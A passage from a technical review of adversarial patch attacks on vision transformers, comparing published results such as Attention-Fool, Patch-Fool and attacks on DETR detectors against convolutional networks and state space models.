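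They also copied the changes made for an image's central patch to other positions in the same image. The copies still did noticeable damage at neighbouring positions but little damage farther away. The changes that make a patch attract attention are therefore specific to its position in the image.

### Why ordinary gradients miss the attention weights

Attention-Fool starts from an explanation of why a standard attack might overlook attention. An altered token acts on a head's output through both its value and its attention weight. If $X$ holds the token vectors and $W_V$ produces the values, the product rule splits the gradient into two parts, written here loosely:

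$$\nabla\left[A(X)\,X\,W_V\right] = \left[(\nabla A(X))\,X + A(X)\,\nabla X\right] W_V$$

The first part describes how the attention weights change, and the second describes how the content changes while the weights stay fixed. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the ratio of the first part to the second in the first six layers of five ViT and DeiT models. The median ratios ranged from 0.027 to 0.066, so the first part was typically about 20 times smaller. An attack such as PGD therefore mainly optimizes what the patch contributes to other tokens and does little to optimize how much they attend to it.

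The gradient is small because of the softmax. In the example with 197 tokens, a token with a weight of 0.5% has a slope of only 0.005. The slope is even smaller if another token already dominates. If that token has a score of 10 and all the others have a score of 0, the slope for each of the others is about 0.00005. The attacker could still take half of the attention by raising one of those scores to 10, but the gradient at the start barely reflects this.

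Jain and Dutta (2024) describe a related problem in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. When a score is far below the highest one, its exponential in the softmax can be too small for the computer to represent, and the weight becomes zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when the gap is about 100. The gradient through that weight then vanishes, so the attack gets no information about it.

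These obstacles weaken ordinary attacks but do not stop them. The ratio of 1 to 20 describes an unaltered image, and the slope in the example grows more than fortyfold as the score rises from 0 to 6. Changes to a token's content in one layer also alter its key in the next. An attack that follows only the cross-entropy loss can therefore still shift attention.

Wei and colleagues had discarded the attention part of the gradient to make attacks transfer between models. That is compatible with the reasoning behind Attention-Fool, because misdirecting attention may depend on details of one particular model. It would then be more useful to a white-box attacker than to someone attacking a model they cannot inspect.

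### When attention is easy to misdirect

Lovisotto and colleagues studied what makes capture easy in a simplified attention head. The coordinates of each token vector are random, with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The model multiplies each vector by $-w$ to get the query and by $w$ to get the key. The attacker may change each coordinate of one token by at most $\epsilon$, and succeeds if at least 95% of queries give that token a weight of 0.99 or more.

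If $\mu$ is positive, a strong attack is to subtract $\epsilon$ from every coordinate. The score between the altered key and a typical query then rises by about

$$\Delta s \approx w^2 \, \epsilon \, \mu \sqrt{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With $w = \mu = \epsilon = 1$ and $d = 64$, the rise is 8. Three properties make the attack easier, as the simulations confirmed:

- Larger projection weights magnify the change twice, once in the key and once in the query. Doubling $w$ quadruples the rise.
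- More dimensions let the attacker add up more small changes.
- Inputs with a mean far from zero put the queries in one cluster and the keys in another, so that moving one key towards the queries raises its score with nearly all of them. If $\mu$ is 0, the same change raises the score for about half of the queries and lowers it for the rest.

Giving queries and keys opposite signs separates the two clusters by construction, so the simulation cannot show how common this arrangement is. Lovisotto and colleagues connect the simulation to real models by pointing out that the layers before attention usually give its inputs a non-zero mean. They also measured the largest singular value of $W_Q W_K^\top$, the product of the query and key matrices. This value is the largest factor by which the product can stretch a vector.

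| Layer | ViT-B or DeiT-B before training | ViT-B after training | DeiT-B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 60.96 | 175.28 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 22.67 | 65.86 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 11.76 | 54.19 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 4.83 | 28.72 |

Training increased the largest singular value 76-fold in ViT-B's first layer and more than 200-fold in DeiT-B's. The models therefore acquire this vulnerable condition in training; the attention formula alone does not produce it. But the singular values do not predict which trained model is weaker, since DeiT-B has the larger value in all six layers measured and still withstood Attention-Fool better than ViT-B. The largest singular value measures the stretch in only one direction, which an attacker limited to real pixel values may not be able to use.

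### Attention-Fool's loss and results

Attention-Fool avoids the flat part of the softmax by working with the scores that go into it. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the loss is the average score between all $n$ queries and the patch's key:

$$L^{hl} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j} \frac{q_j \cdot k_p}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Raising a score by 1 changes this average by the same amount whether the patch currently has 0.5% of the attention or almost none. Patch-Fool's term uses the weights after the softmax, so the small gradients still affect it.

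The attack combines the heads' losses with a smooth maximum, $\log \sum_h e^{L^{hl}}$, and then combines the layers in the same way. This favours a large effect on a few heads over a small effect on all of them. For example, losses of 3, 0 and 0 on three heads give a smooth maximum of 3.1, while a loss of 1 on each gives 2.1, although the average is the same. A second version of the loss counts only the class token's query, because the final answer depends on that token.

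The attack also rescales the queries and keys in each head to an average length of 1, so that heads with naturally large scores do not dominate. Without this step, the attention loss overwhelmed the attempt to change the answer, and ViT-B kept 81.6% accuracy, close to its 85.0% without an attack. Fu and colleagues' uncorrected sum had failed in a similar way. Capturing attention evidently does not help an attacker unless the captured tokens also receive misleading content.

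Lovisotto and colleagues put a 16-by-16-pixel patch in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images, where it covered exactly one token. They allowed any valid pixel values and ran 250 steps of PGD. A stronger version added momentum, which averages recent gradients to keep the attack moving in a consistent direction. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. The last two columns show results for the momentum version with an attention loss added.

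| Model | No attack | PGD | PGD with momentum | Plus loss for all queries | Plus loss for class token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 55.1 | 49.0 | n/a | n/a |
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel input | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 16.8 | 19.3 | 13.1 |
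| DeiT-B, 384-pixel input | 82.0 | 58.8 | 41.7 | 39.8 | 40.6 |

For ViT-B, momentum lowered accuracy from 13.5% to 3.1%, and the attention loss lowered it to nearly zero. The attention loss helped most on ViT-B with the larger input, where one patch covers only 0.17% of the image. It helped much less against the two larger DeiTs, and the version for all queries slightly weakened the attack on DeiT-B. Better optimisation generally strengthened the attacks more than the attention loss.

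Lovisotto and colleagues tested Patch-Fool's loss in the same corner, with PGD and momentum in place of Adam. It left ViT-B with 17.5% accuracy and DeiT-B with 52.9%, a weaker attack than using no attention loss. They take this as confirmation that a loss should act before the softmax. However, the change of optimiser could also explain the result, because Fu and colleagues had found that their attention term helped when used with Adam and the gradient correction, but hurt when they added it without the correction.

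### Whether the comparison with ResNet-50 is fair

Using an extra loss against transformers but not convolutional networks could make transformers look weaker by comparison than they are. In the corner experiment, however, the ranking did not depend on the extra loss. Under PGD with momentum and the cross-entropy loss alone, ResNet-50 kept 49.0% accuracy, DeiT-B 16.8% and ViT-B 3.1%. The attention losses only widened the gap. They matter more for Patch-Fool's largest pair, where the extra term turned a tie between DeiT-B and ResNet-152 into a small lead for ResNet-152.

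A black-box attack that searched for a harmful patch by random trial, without gradients, gave the same ranking. It left ResNet-50 at 70.8% accuracy, DeiT-B at 57.3% and ViT-B at 49.8%, which makes it less likely that misleading gradients protected the ResNet. The black-box attack was also much weaker against every model, so Attention-Fool's near-total success against ViT-B depends on access to the model's internals.

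The fixed corner is a more serious problem. Fixing the position lets researchers compare losses without the choice of position interfering, which was the purpose of the experiment, but the corner favours the ResNet. With the patch in the centre, ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD with momentum fell to 31.1%, while DeiT-B's was 20.9%. The gap shrank from 32 points to 10. Fu and colleagues, who let the attacker choose the position, found only 24.00% for ResNet-50. The 49.0% score therefore measures how well the network ignores the top left corner of the image, and is weak evidence of the most damage one patch can do. Part of the difference between the two papers may come from the models, since the two versions of ResNet-50 had different accuracies before the attack.

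Success also depends on the attacker's goal. When the patch had to make the model predict one particular wrong class, it succeeded 42.7% of the time against ViT-B and 38.9% against ResNet-50. Adding an attention loss changed the ViT-B figure by less than one percentage point. The patch succeeded much more often against DeiT-B, at 75.2%. ViT-B's extreme weakness in the untargeted test therefore does not mean that an attacker can easily make it predict a chosen class. The targeted test used a single target class, so another class might give a different ranking.

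These experiments did not include an equally specialised loss for ResNets, so the results with the shared loss are better evidence for comparing the architectures. Attention-Fool is best understood as a tighter estimate of the transformers' robustness.

### Attacks on attention in object detectors

An object detector finds every object in an image and draws a box around it. DETR, the first widely used detector built on a transformer, begins with a convolutional network that turns the image into a grid of features. Each position in the grid becomes a token. An encoder passes information between the tokens through self-attention, and a decoder uses the result to predict the objects. The usual metric is mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that measures the accuracy of both labels and boxes.

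Lovisotto and colleagues used Attention-Fool to make DETR miss objects in a test on 100 images. They placed a 64-by-64-pixel patch, less than 0.64% of the image, near the top left corner and aimed the loss at one token in the first encoder layer. To avoid counting purely local damage, they ignored boxes that mostly overlapped the patch.

| Convolutional network inside DETR | No attack | Detection loss only | Both losses | Attention loss only |
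|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 | 29.52 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 | 2.05 |

The attention loss had a far larger effect here than against most image classifiers. Against the ResNet-101 version, it worked just as well without any attempt to change the detector's output. The researchers traced the damage to a single token by replacing the attacked token's key with the one from the unaltered image, after which the score under both losses recovered from 2.07 to 48.85. A small patch in a corner can hide objects elsewhere in the picture by capturing attention.

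Newer detectors often use *deformable attention*, in which each query reads only a few positions, for example four, which it predicts from its own features. No single key is available to all queries, so the original way of capturing attention largely fails. *Attention Deficit is Ordered!* (Alam, Alouani and colleagues, 2023) adapts the attack by changing which positions the queries read. One patch redirects them towards a second patch, which contains the pattern that disrupts detection. Patches covering less than 0.4% of the image reduced the average precision of Deformable DETR to 0% on 40 test images.

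Later work has also tried to make patches work against detectors they were not trained on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*, argue that one patch cannot easily attract attention from both object and background tokens, because their features differ too much. Their patch sits on the object and is designed to draw attention only from tokens inside the object's box. It also interferes with the decoder's attention to the encoder's output. They trained patches on DETR and tested them on five other transformer detectors, using photographs of pedestrians. The average score fell by about 58 points, compared with 36 for patches trained with Patch-Fool's loss. Most of the improvement came from the change to the encoder loss, which lowered the score by 52 points without the decoder part.

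Attacks that use no patch can also change attention. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) reported that PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack shrank the regions highlighted in DETR's attention maps. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) used a learned map to concentrate small pixel changes on the most vulnerable regions. Their attack optimised the detection loss and disrupted attention as a side effect.

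Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) made that disruption the sole objective in *Corrupting Attention*. Their attack changes every pixel by up to 8/255 and pushes the attention scores of tokens inside detected objects towards a chosen pattern, such as equal scores for every key. It reduced DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 0.97 in ten steps, compared with 4.1 for the attack by Yahn and colleagues. Random noise of the same size left DETR's mAP at 39.9. Three other patterns, including a reversed ranking and a random shuffle, brought it below 3. The attack also worked on deformable attention, where it reduced the mAP of DINO-Swin-L, a large detector, from 56.8 to 1.44.

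These experiments support Lovisotto and colleagues' argument about the softmax. Jayasundara and colleagues' attack left DETR with a score of 7.96 when it aimed for equal attention weights after the softmax, compared with 0.97 when it aimed for equal attention scores before the softmax. They conclude that the weakness lies in the attention structure, but their attack doesn't isolate that structure, because the altered pixels pass through DETR's convolutional network first and change the content of the tokens as well as the attention between them. Swapping a single key back, as in the Attention-Fool test, separates the two effects more cleanly.

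## Whether attention is the cause of the weakness

Gu and colleagues argue that self-attention makes vision transformers weak against adversarial patches. They claim that the robustness gap between DeiT and ResNet remains when both are trained the same way, that an adversarial patch draws a transformer's attention to itself, and that the gap shrinks in models that have no attention or confine it to small areas.

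In one sense attention has to be involved. It is the only part of a ViT that moves information from one token to another, so without it an altered patch could never reach the class token. The claim worth testing is that attackers succeed because they can raise the patch's attention weight. In the first layer, only the altered patch has changed. Let $A$ and $A'$ be its weight in the update of some other token before and after the attack, let $v$ and $v'$ be its value before and after, and let $r$ be the weighted average of all the other tokens' values. The head's output for that token then changes by

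$$\Delta o = A'(v' - r) - A(v - r)$$

If the attention weights were fixed, $A'$ would equal $A$ and the head's output would change by $A(v' - v)$. For a patch with a weight of 0.005, the head would pass on only 0.5% of the change in the patch's content. An attacker who raises that weight to 0.5 gets about half of the new content through.

### The gap after equal training

Gu and colleagues trained two pairs of models on ImageNet with the DeiT recipe. The larger pair was DeiT-small (22 million parameters, 79.85% accuracy) and ResNet-50 (25 million, 78.79%). The smaller pair was DeiT-tiny (5 million, 72.18%) and ResNet-18 (12 million, 69.39%). The attack filled one or more image patches with noise, then changed the pixels in those patches to any valid values that raised the loss. The table gives fooling rates in per cent.

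| Model | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 61.5 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 77.1 | 87.2 |
| DeiT-tiny | 63.3 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 100 |
| ResNet-18 | 39.4 | 73.8 | 90.0 | 96.1 |

With one patch, the attack fooled DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet-50. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong class, chosen at random for each image, it still succeeded more often against DeiT-small (24.9%) than against ResNet-50 (7.4%). Successful attacks on the DeiTs also took fewer steps, averaging 65 for DeiT-tiny compared with 342 for ResNet-18.

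Each rate is an average over 19,600 altered images, which would match 100 photographs with the patch placed in each of the 196 positions. So the rates seem to apply to a patch in a typical position, not the best position an attacker could find.

The networks were trained the same way, so the training recipe cannot explain the gap, but they differ in more than attention. DeiT normalises each token's vector separately, whereas a standard ResNet normalises across a batch of images. Such choices can greatly change the fooling rate, even in networks without attention. In an appendix, Gu and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A version with weight standardisation, which rescales the weights of each filter, had a fooling rate of 51.3%. Adding group normalisation, which normalises groups of channels within each image, raised the rate to 71.1% and left accuracy near 94%. That increase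 is almost two-thirds of the gap between DeiT-small and ResNet-50.

### Random damage

The ranking reverses when the corruption is not designed to fool the model. Gu and colleagues applied 15 kinds of natural corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at the highest severity to randomly chosen image patches. They used 10,000 images that both models in a pair classified correctly. These are the fooling rates, in per cent.

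| Model | 32 patches | 96 patches | 160 patches | All 196 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 1.8 | 7.4 | 22.1 | 38.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.7 | 18.2 | 43.4 | 49.8 |
| DeiT-tiny | 6.4 | 14.6 | 35.8 | 55.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.8 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 |

"Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?" reports that vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks to naturally corrupted patches but more vulnerable to adversarial ones, and attributes both results to attention. Because a transformer computes its attention weights from the image, it can give little weight to a patch that looks like noise, but an attacker can design a patch that receives a lot. In the paper's example images, DeiT attended less to corrupted patches that covered the main object, while ResNet's feature maps hardly changed.

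Selective attention can only partly explain DeiT-small's robustness to natural corruption. With all 196 patches corrupted, DeiT-small had no clean patches to attend to, yet its fooling rate was still 11 percentage points lower than ResNet-50's. Its relative advantage did shrink, as expected if selective attention helps. ResNet-50's fooling rate was 2.5 times DeiT-small's with 96 corrupted patches and 1.3 times with all 196.

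### Whether the patch attracts attention

Gu and colleagues compared the two architectures by computing the gradient of the correct class with respect to each pixel of the attacked image. They measured how much of the total gradient lay inside the adversarial patch and how often the largest single value was there.

| Model | Share of total gradient in the patch | Largest value in the patch |
|---|---|---|
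| DeiT-small | 1.98% | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.42% | 0.17% |
| DeiT-tiny | 1.04% | 3.67% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.24% | 0.01% |

The patch covers 0.51% of the image, so DeiT-small's gradient was about four times as concentrated there as it would be if spread evenly, and ResNet-50's was slightly less concentrated there than an even spread. The attack fooled DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet-50, but this alone could hardly explain why the largest value fell inside the patch almost 50 times as often for DeiT-small.

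Still, about 98% of DeiT-small's gradient lay outside the adversarial patch. Gu and colleagues derive their defence by assuming that the patch's attention weight is close to 1, but these gradient measurements do not establish that. A gradient shows how much a small change to a pixel would affect the answer, not how much attention the patch receives. To examine attention itself, they used attention rollout, which combines the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate each image patch's contribution. The resulting maps show attention moving to the adversarial patch, but only in example images, and the method does not work for ResNets.

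A patch could also attract attention as a side effect of an attack that succeeds through its content. Gu and colleagues' attack used only the ordinary loss, and Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient of this loss mostly bypasses the attention weights. Restoring the original attention weights while keeping the altered content could separate the two effects, but Gu and colleagues did not report such a test on DeiT. The nearest equivalent is Lovisotto and colleagues' experiment on the object detector DETR, in which restoring one token's original key undid most of the damage. That is good evidence that an attack can work through attention, but their patch had been trained to attract attention, unlike Gu and colleagues' patch.

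The attention explanation is still in use. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), which proposes a defence for vision transformers, describes adversarial patches as increasing how much other tokens attend to the altered token. It also describes patches as dominating the feature maps of convolutional networks, so patches can draw the focus of both kinds of model away from the object.

### Position and alignment

Patch position matters much more for ResNets than for DeiTs. Gu and colleagues mapped the fooling rate at each of the 196 grid positions. For ResNet-18, the rate averages 19% in the four corners and 56% in the four central positions. For DeiT-tiny, the figures are 71% and 66%. The gap between the models is about 52 percentage points in the corners but only about 10 in the centre. Lovisotto and colleagues also found a gap of about 10 points between DeiT-B and ResNet-50 with the patch in the centre.

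ResNet might have been weakest at the centre because ImageNet photographs usually have their main object there. Gu and colleagues therefore attacked ResNet on images with objects in the corners, and the centre was still its weakest area. DeiT's attack success rates were similar across positions, even on images with centred objects. Gu and colleagues suggest that central pixels influence more of a ResNet's neurons, while every patch in a transformer can interact with every other. Much of the average gap may therefore come from how little influence the edges of an image have in a ResNet. A model could give the edges more influence by connecting all positions, without letting an attacker change the weights between them.

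How often an adversarial patch fools DeiT depends on whether it is aligned with the model's patch grid. Gu and colleagues made an adversarial patch for one position, then moved it without changing its pixels. The table gives the fooling rate after the move, in per cent.

| Model | 1 pixel | 16 pixels | 32 pixels | 16 pixels in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 0.27 | 8.43 | 4.26 | 4.97 |
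| DeiT-tiny | 2.54 | 29.15 | 18.19 | 21.23 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Moving the adversarial patch by 16 pixels places it exactly over the next token, and this fools DeiT much more often than moving it by one pixel. Gu and colleagues call the moved patch "highly effective", which is too strong for DeiT-small, since its fooling rate fell from 61.5% to 8.43% after the 16-pixel move. They attribute the difference to attention, which an aligned patch can still attract, while a one-pixel move destroys the pattern. But alignment would matter even without attention, because any ViT first multiplies the pixels of each image patch by a fixed matrix. The token therefore has the same content as before, apart from its position vector, only if the move is aligned.

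A patch works better off the grid when it is optimised for that position. When Gu and colleagues placed the adversarial patch at a random position and optimised it there, DeiT-small's fooling rate fell only from 61.5% to 47.9%. This tests the token's role more cleanly than Joshi and colleagues' smaller squares, because the number of altered pixels stays at 256. Gu and colleagues report that DeiT remained more vulnerable than ResNet. If ResNet-50's rate stayed near 30.6%, as expected for a network without a patch grid, misalignment removed a little under half of the gap, and the rest does not depend on controlling one complete token.

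Alignment matters even less for large patches. In *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, Shao (2023) trained a small network to generate a single patch meant to make a model assign a chosen wrong class to any image, wherever the patch appeared. This is a different Shao from the one behind the 2021 pixel-level comparison. Against ViT-B/16, the patch succeeded 6.7% of the time at 48 by 48 pixels, 69.6% at 64 by 64 and 97.1% at 80 by 80, which is about 13% of the image. A patch of 48 by 48 pixels or more always covers at least four complete image patches, so the attacker controls some whole tokens even when the patch is misaligned.

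### Models with less attention or none

MLP-Mixer is the most useful control in Gu and colleagues' study. It mixes image patches with fixed weights instead of attention, so an attacker can change a patch's content but not the weights. The base version had a fooling rate of 31.36%, about the same as ResNet-50's and half that of DeiT-small. Joshi and colleagues' results showed a similar pattern with one altered token, but much less clearly with two.

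The difference in model size complicates this comparison. The base version of MLP-Mixer has about 59 million parameters, more than twice as many as DeiT-small, and larger models can be better at resisting a one-patch attack. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, DeiT-base resisted the attack better than DeiT-small.

Two other models in Gu and colleagues' study fit the attention explanation. Swin, which confines attention to small windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. LeViT, a hybrid of convolutional layers and attention, was less robust than the convolutional networks but more robust than the ViTs. However, both models also differ from a plain ViT in other ways. Swin, for instance, starts with tokens of 4 by 4 pixels and merges them in stages, much as a ResNet reduces resolution in stages.

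Swin's resistance also depends on the attack. Shao's 48-by-48-pixel patch succeeded 59.5% of the time against Swin-B and 6.7% against ViT-B/16. It covered nine times as many pixels as Gu and colleagues' patch, and the same patch had to make the model predict a chosen class on every image. The models were also public versions whose training was not matched. Confining attention may therefore help against one small patch but not against larger ones.

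Du, Li and Xu (2024), in *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, provide another control. A state space model reads tokens in order and updates an internal state at each one, so it needs no attention. Vim keeps the layout of a ViT but replaces the attention blocks with state space blocks, and VMamba does the same with a layout like Swin's. Du and colleagues ran Patch-Fool on 2,500 images, attacking randomly chosen patches. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

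| Model | How tokens exchange information | No attack | 1 patch | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | attention across the image | 81.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Swin-T | attention within windows | 81.5 | 40.3 | 2.2 |
| VMamba-T | scans, with a layout like Swin's | 83.1 | 50.7 | 11.5 |
| Vim-small | scans, with a layout like ViT's | 84.7 | 63.5 | 21.0 |

The 57-point difference between Vim-small and DeiT-S is the largest in any of these controls and supports Gu and colleagues. In layouts like Swin's, however, replacing attention gained only 10 points. Vim and VMamba also compute some of the scan's parameters from the image, so an attacker can influence how strongly a token affects the rest. If these models really are robust, input-dependent weights cannot fully explain the weakness, and a more likely cause is that softmax lets one token take weight away from all the others.

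The state space models may look more robust than they are. Du and colleagues ran PGD on four VMamba models while blocking the gradient through the scan's step size parameter. On three of them, this lowered robust accuracy by a further 7 to 11 points. The attack improved when it ignored part of the gradient, so the full gradient was misleading, and a better attack might find many more errors. Du and colleagues instead interpret the result as a protective property of the parameter.

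Du and colleagues also blanked out random image patches, and Swin kept far more accuracy than VMamba. As with DeiT and ResNet, the model with attention was more robust to random damage but less robust to a patch designed to fool it.

In these controls, plain ViTs with attention across the whole image are consistently the easiest to fool with one small patch, but no two models differ only in attention. Gu and colleagues came closest to changing attention alone. They slightly flattened DeiT's attention weights, which lowered its fooling rate. Attention therefore probably causes part of the gap, but the share due to normalisation, layout and reach is unknown.

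### How the damage spreads

Other parts of a transformer besides attention can amplify an attack. Each layer also contains a small feed-forward network, or MLP, which processes every token separately. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) followed 500 attacked images through the 12 layers of ViT-B. The attack made slight changes across each whole image so that its final representation would match that of an image from another class. The class token's vector stayed close to the original image's in the first three layers, drifted away from it in the middle layers, and separated sharply in the last three.

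They also looked for internal units that ranked among the most important 2% for the altered image but not for the original. These units made up 30 to 40% of the top 2% in the middle layers and 60 to 70% in later ones, then their share fell at the end. The effect appeared earlier and more strongly in the MLPs than in the attention blocks. These results may not hold for a patch attack, because a change to the whole image reaches every token directly, while the effect of one altered patch must travel through attention before the MLPs can amplify it in other tokens.

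If concentrated attention makes transformers vulnerable, spreading it out should help. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on anomaly detection, which means finding defects in images such as product photographs and brain scans. They added a term to adversarial training that raises small attention weights. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, this improved detection and localisation by 8 to 13 points on a 100-point scale across four datasets.

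The theoretical argument is weaker than this result. It gives an upper limit on the size of the change an attacker needs, and this limit is higher when attention is spread out. But a higher upper limit doesn't mean that the attacker needs a larger change. Also, in the argument's case of concentrated attention, each token attends only to itself, so an altered patch could never affect the class token. This is the opposite of a patch that draws attention from all the other tokens.

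Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, proved a more precise limit on how fast a head's output can change when its input changes slightly:

$$\lVert J \rVert \le \lVert W_V \rVert \left( \lVert A \rVert + 2 \lVert X \rVert^2 \lVert M \rVert \max_i s_i \right), \qquad s_i \le p_1(1 - p_1 + p_2)$$

Here $A$ is the matrix of attention weights, $X$ holds the token vectors, and $M$ is $W_Q W_K^\top / \sqrt{d}$. The number $s_i$ is the sensitivity of token $i$'s attention weights to its scores, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest of those weights. The next table gives both parts of the limit that depend on attention for 197 tokens that all spread their attention in the same way.

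| Attention of every token | Limit on $s_i$ | $\lVert A \rVert$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all tokens | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| Half on one token, the rest equal | 0.25 | 7.0 |
| Half on each of two tokens | 0.50 | 9.9 |
| 99% on one token, the rest equal | 0.01 | 13.9 |

The attention weights are most sensitive when two tokens compete, and stable when attention is either even or almost entirely on one token. Yudin and colleagues conclude that sufficiently concentrated attention is stabilising. That applies to the weights, but when every token attends to the same one, they all copy its content, so an attacker who controls that token can change them all at once, as the last column shows. Even attention keeps both quantities low. However, the limit covers only small changes, and an attacker who can rewrite a whole patch can shift a head from even attention to attending almost entirely to that patch.

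## When transformers are weaker than convolutional networks and when they are not

Which of the two architectures is weaker changes as an attack on one image patch becomes stronger. Patch-Fool normally rewrites a whole patch, but two limited versions help locate the point where this change happens. The sparse version changes only some of the patch's pixels, while the mild version can change all of them, but only by a limited amount.

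### How many pixels change

Fu and colleagues set the sparse attack's budget as a share of the whole image. One patch is 0.51% of the image, so a budget of 0.05% allows about 25 of its 256 pixels to change. The attack learns both which pixels to change and what values to give them. It gives every pixel a score, changes only those with the highest scores, and uses the gradient to update the scores at each step. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent when all the changed pixels are in one patch.

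| Pixels changed | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | DeiT-B | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (0.05% of the image) | 68.99 | 57.01 | 72.96 | 58.57 |
| 50 (0.10%) | 59.74 | 48.96 | 65.26 | 48.12 |
| 151 (0.30%) | 26.84 | 30.69 | 41.23 | 29.89 |
| 201 (0.40%) | 16.63 | 26.52 | 32.13 | 25.12 |
| 256 (whole patch, ordinary loss) | 6.25 | 24.00 | 22.12 | 22.64 |

DeiT-S is 12 points more accurate than ResNet-50 when the attack changes a tenth of the patch, but 4 points less accurate at 151 pixels. At a budget of 0.5%, which is nearly the whole patch, it is 16 points less accurate (7.89% against 24.00%). DeiT-B is still 7 points ahead of ResNet-152 at 201 pixels and loses its lead only when the attack changes the whole patch. Fu and colleagues conclude that transformers are weaker than convolutional networks against densely packed changes. But such changes only bring DeiT-B level with ResNet-152, unless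 the attack also uses the attention loss.

The transformer does better relative to the convolutional network when an attack spreads the same number of pixels over more patches. With a budget of 0.5% of pixels spread over four patches, DeiT-S kept 3.61% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 6.93%. Over 16 patches, their accuracy was about equal. When the attack could use the whole image, DeiT-S kept 3.57% and ResNet-50 only 0.16%.

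That last result contradicts the 2021 token attack, in which 256 scattered pixels did more damage to DeiT than to ResNet-50. The models' weights differed, and the 2021 attack probably also missed many changes that would have fooled the ResNet. Fu and colleagues' search also misses some effective changes. DeiT-S's accuracy rose from 1.44% to 3.57% when the attack could use all the patches instead of 16, whereas a perfect attack would do at least as well with more patches available. The transformer's small lead at this budget is therefore uncertain. At 0.05% its lead is much larger, at 19 points when the attack can use the whole image.

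### How much each pixel changes

The mild version gives a similar crossover. Each cell in the next table shows the robust accuracy of DeiT-S, then ResNet-50, in per cent.

| Largest change to a pixel value | 1 patch | 2 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.83 / 51.16 | 54.65 / 36.70 | 28.33 / 15.02 |
| 16/255 | 60.62 / 43.71 | 34.62 / 23.16 | 7.25 / 5.85 |
| 32/255 | 45.83 / 35.18 | 15.14 / 14.90 | 0.64 / 2.44 |
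| 64/255 | 30.77 / 29.17 | 5.09 / 10.38 | 0.00 / 1.12 |
| 128/255 | 14.50 / 24.64 | 1.16 / 7.65 | 0.00 / 0.41 |
| No limit | 6.25 / 24.00 | 0.20 / 6.65 | 0.00 / 1.04 |

Two of these figures may be copying errors, because Fu and colleagues report exactly the same accuracy for DeiT-Ti as for DeiT-S with two patches at 8/255 and 16/255, but the crossover does not depend on them.

The two models are nearly level at a limit of 64/255 with one patch, 32/255 with two and 16/255 with four. The limit halves each time the number of patches doubles, so the total change at the crossover stays about the same. This pattern doesn't hold for the whole image. When PGD could change every pixel by 0.003, the total change was more than twice as large, yet DeiT-S led by 11.40% to 1.42%. The result therefore depends on whether the change is concentrated in a few patches, as well as on its total size.

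When one patch is attacked, ResNet-50 loses most of its accuracy to small changes, and larger changes have little further effect. Removing the limit of 128/255 on the size of the change lowers its accuracy by less than one point, while DeiT-S drops from 14.50% to 6.25%. This fits the earlier account of attention, in which a small change to a token's score barely affects its weight but a large one can make it dominate. Fu and colleagues did not measure attention weights at each limit, so this explanation is untested.

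### The conflict at 8/255

Gu and colleagues also limited the changes in one patch to 8/255 and found the transformers weaker. Their main text gives fooling rates of 11.2% for DeiT-tiny and 2.9% for ResNet-18. Their appendix gives 3.1% for ResNet-18 and 2.9% for ResNet-50, so the main text probably uses the ResNet-50 figure by mistake. This discrepancy is small, but the appendix also shows that the larger models' fooling rates were much closer together.

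The following table compares the two studies' fooling rates, in per cent, after converting Fu and colleagues' robust accuracies.

| Model | Gu and colleagues | Fu and colleagues, converted |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny | 11.2 | 20.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 3.1 | 36.9 |
| DeiT-small | 4.1 | 16.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.9 | 32.8 |

Most of the disagreement is about the ResNets. Fu and colleagues' rates are two to four times as high for the transformers, but 11 to 12 times as high for the ResNets.

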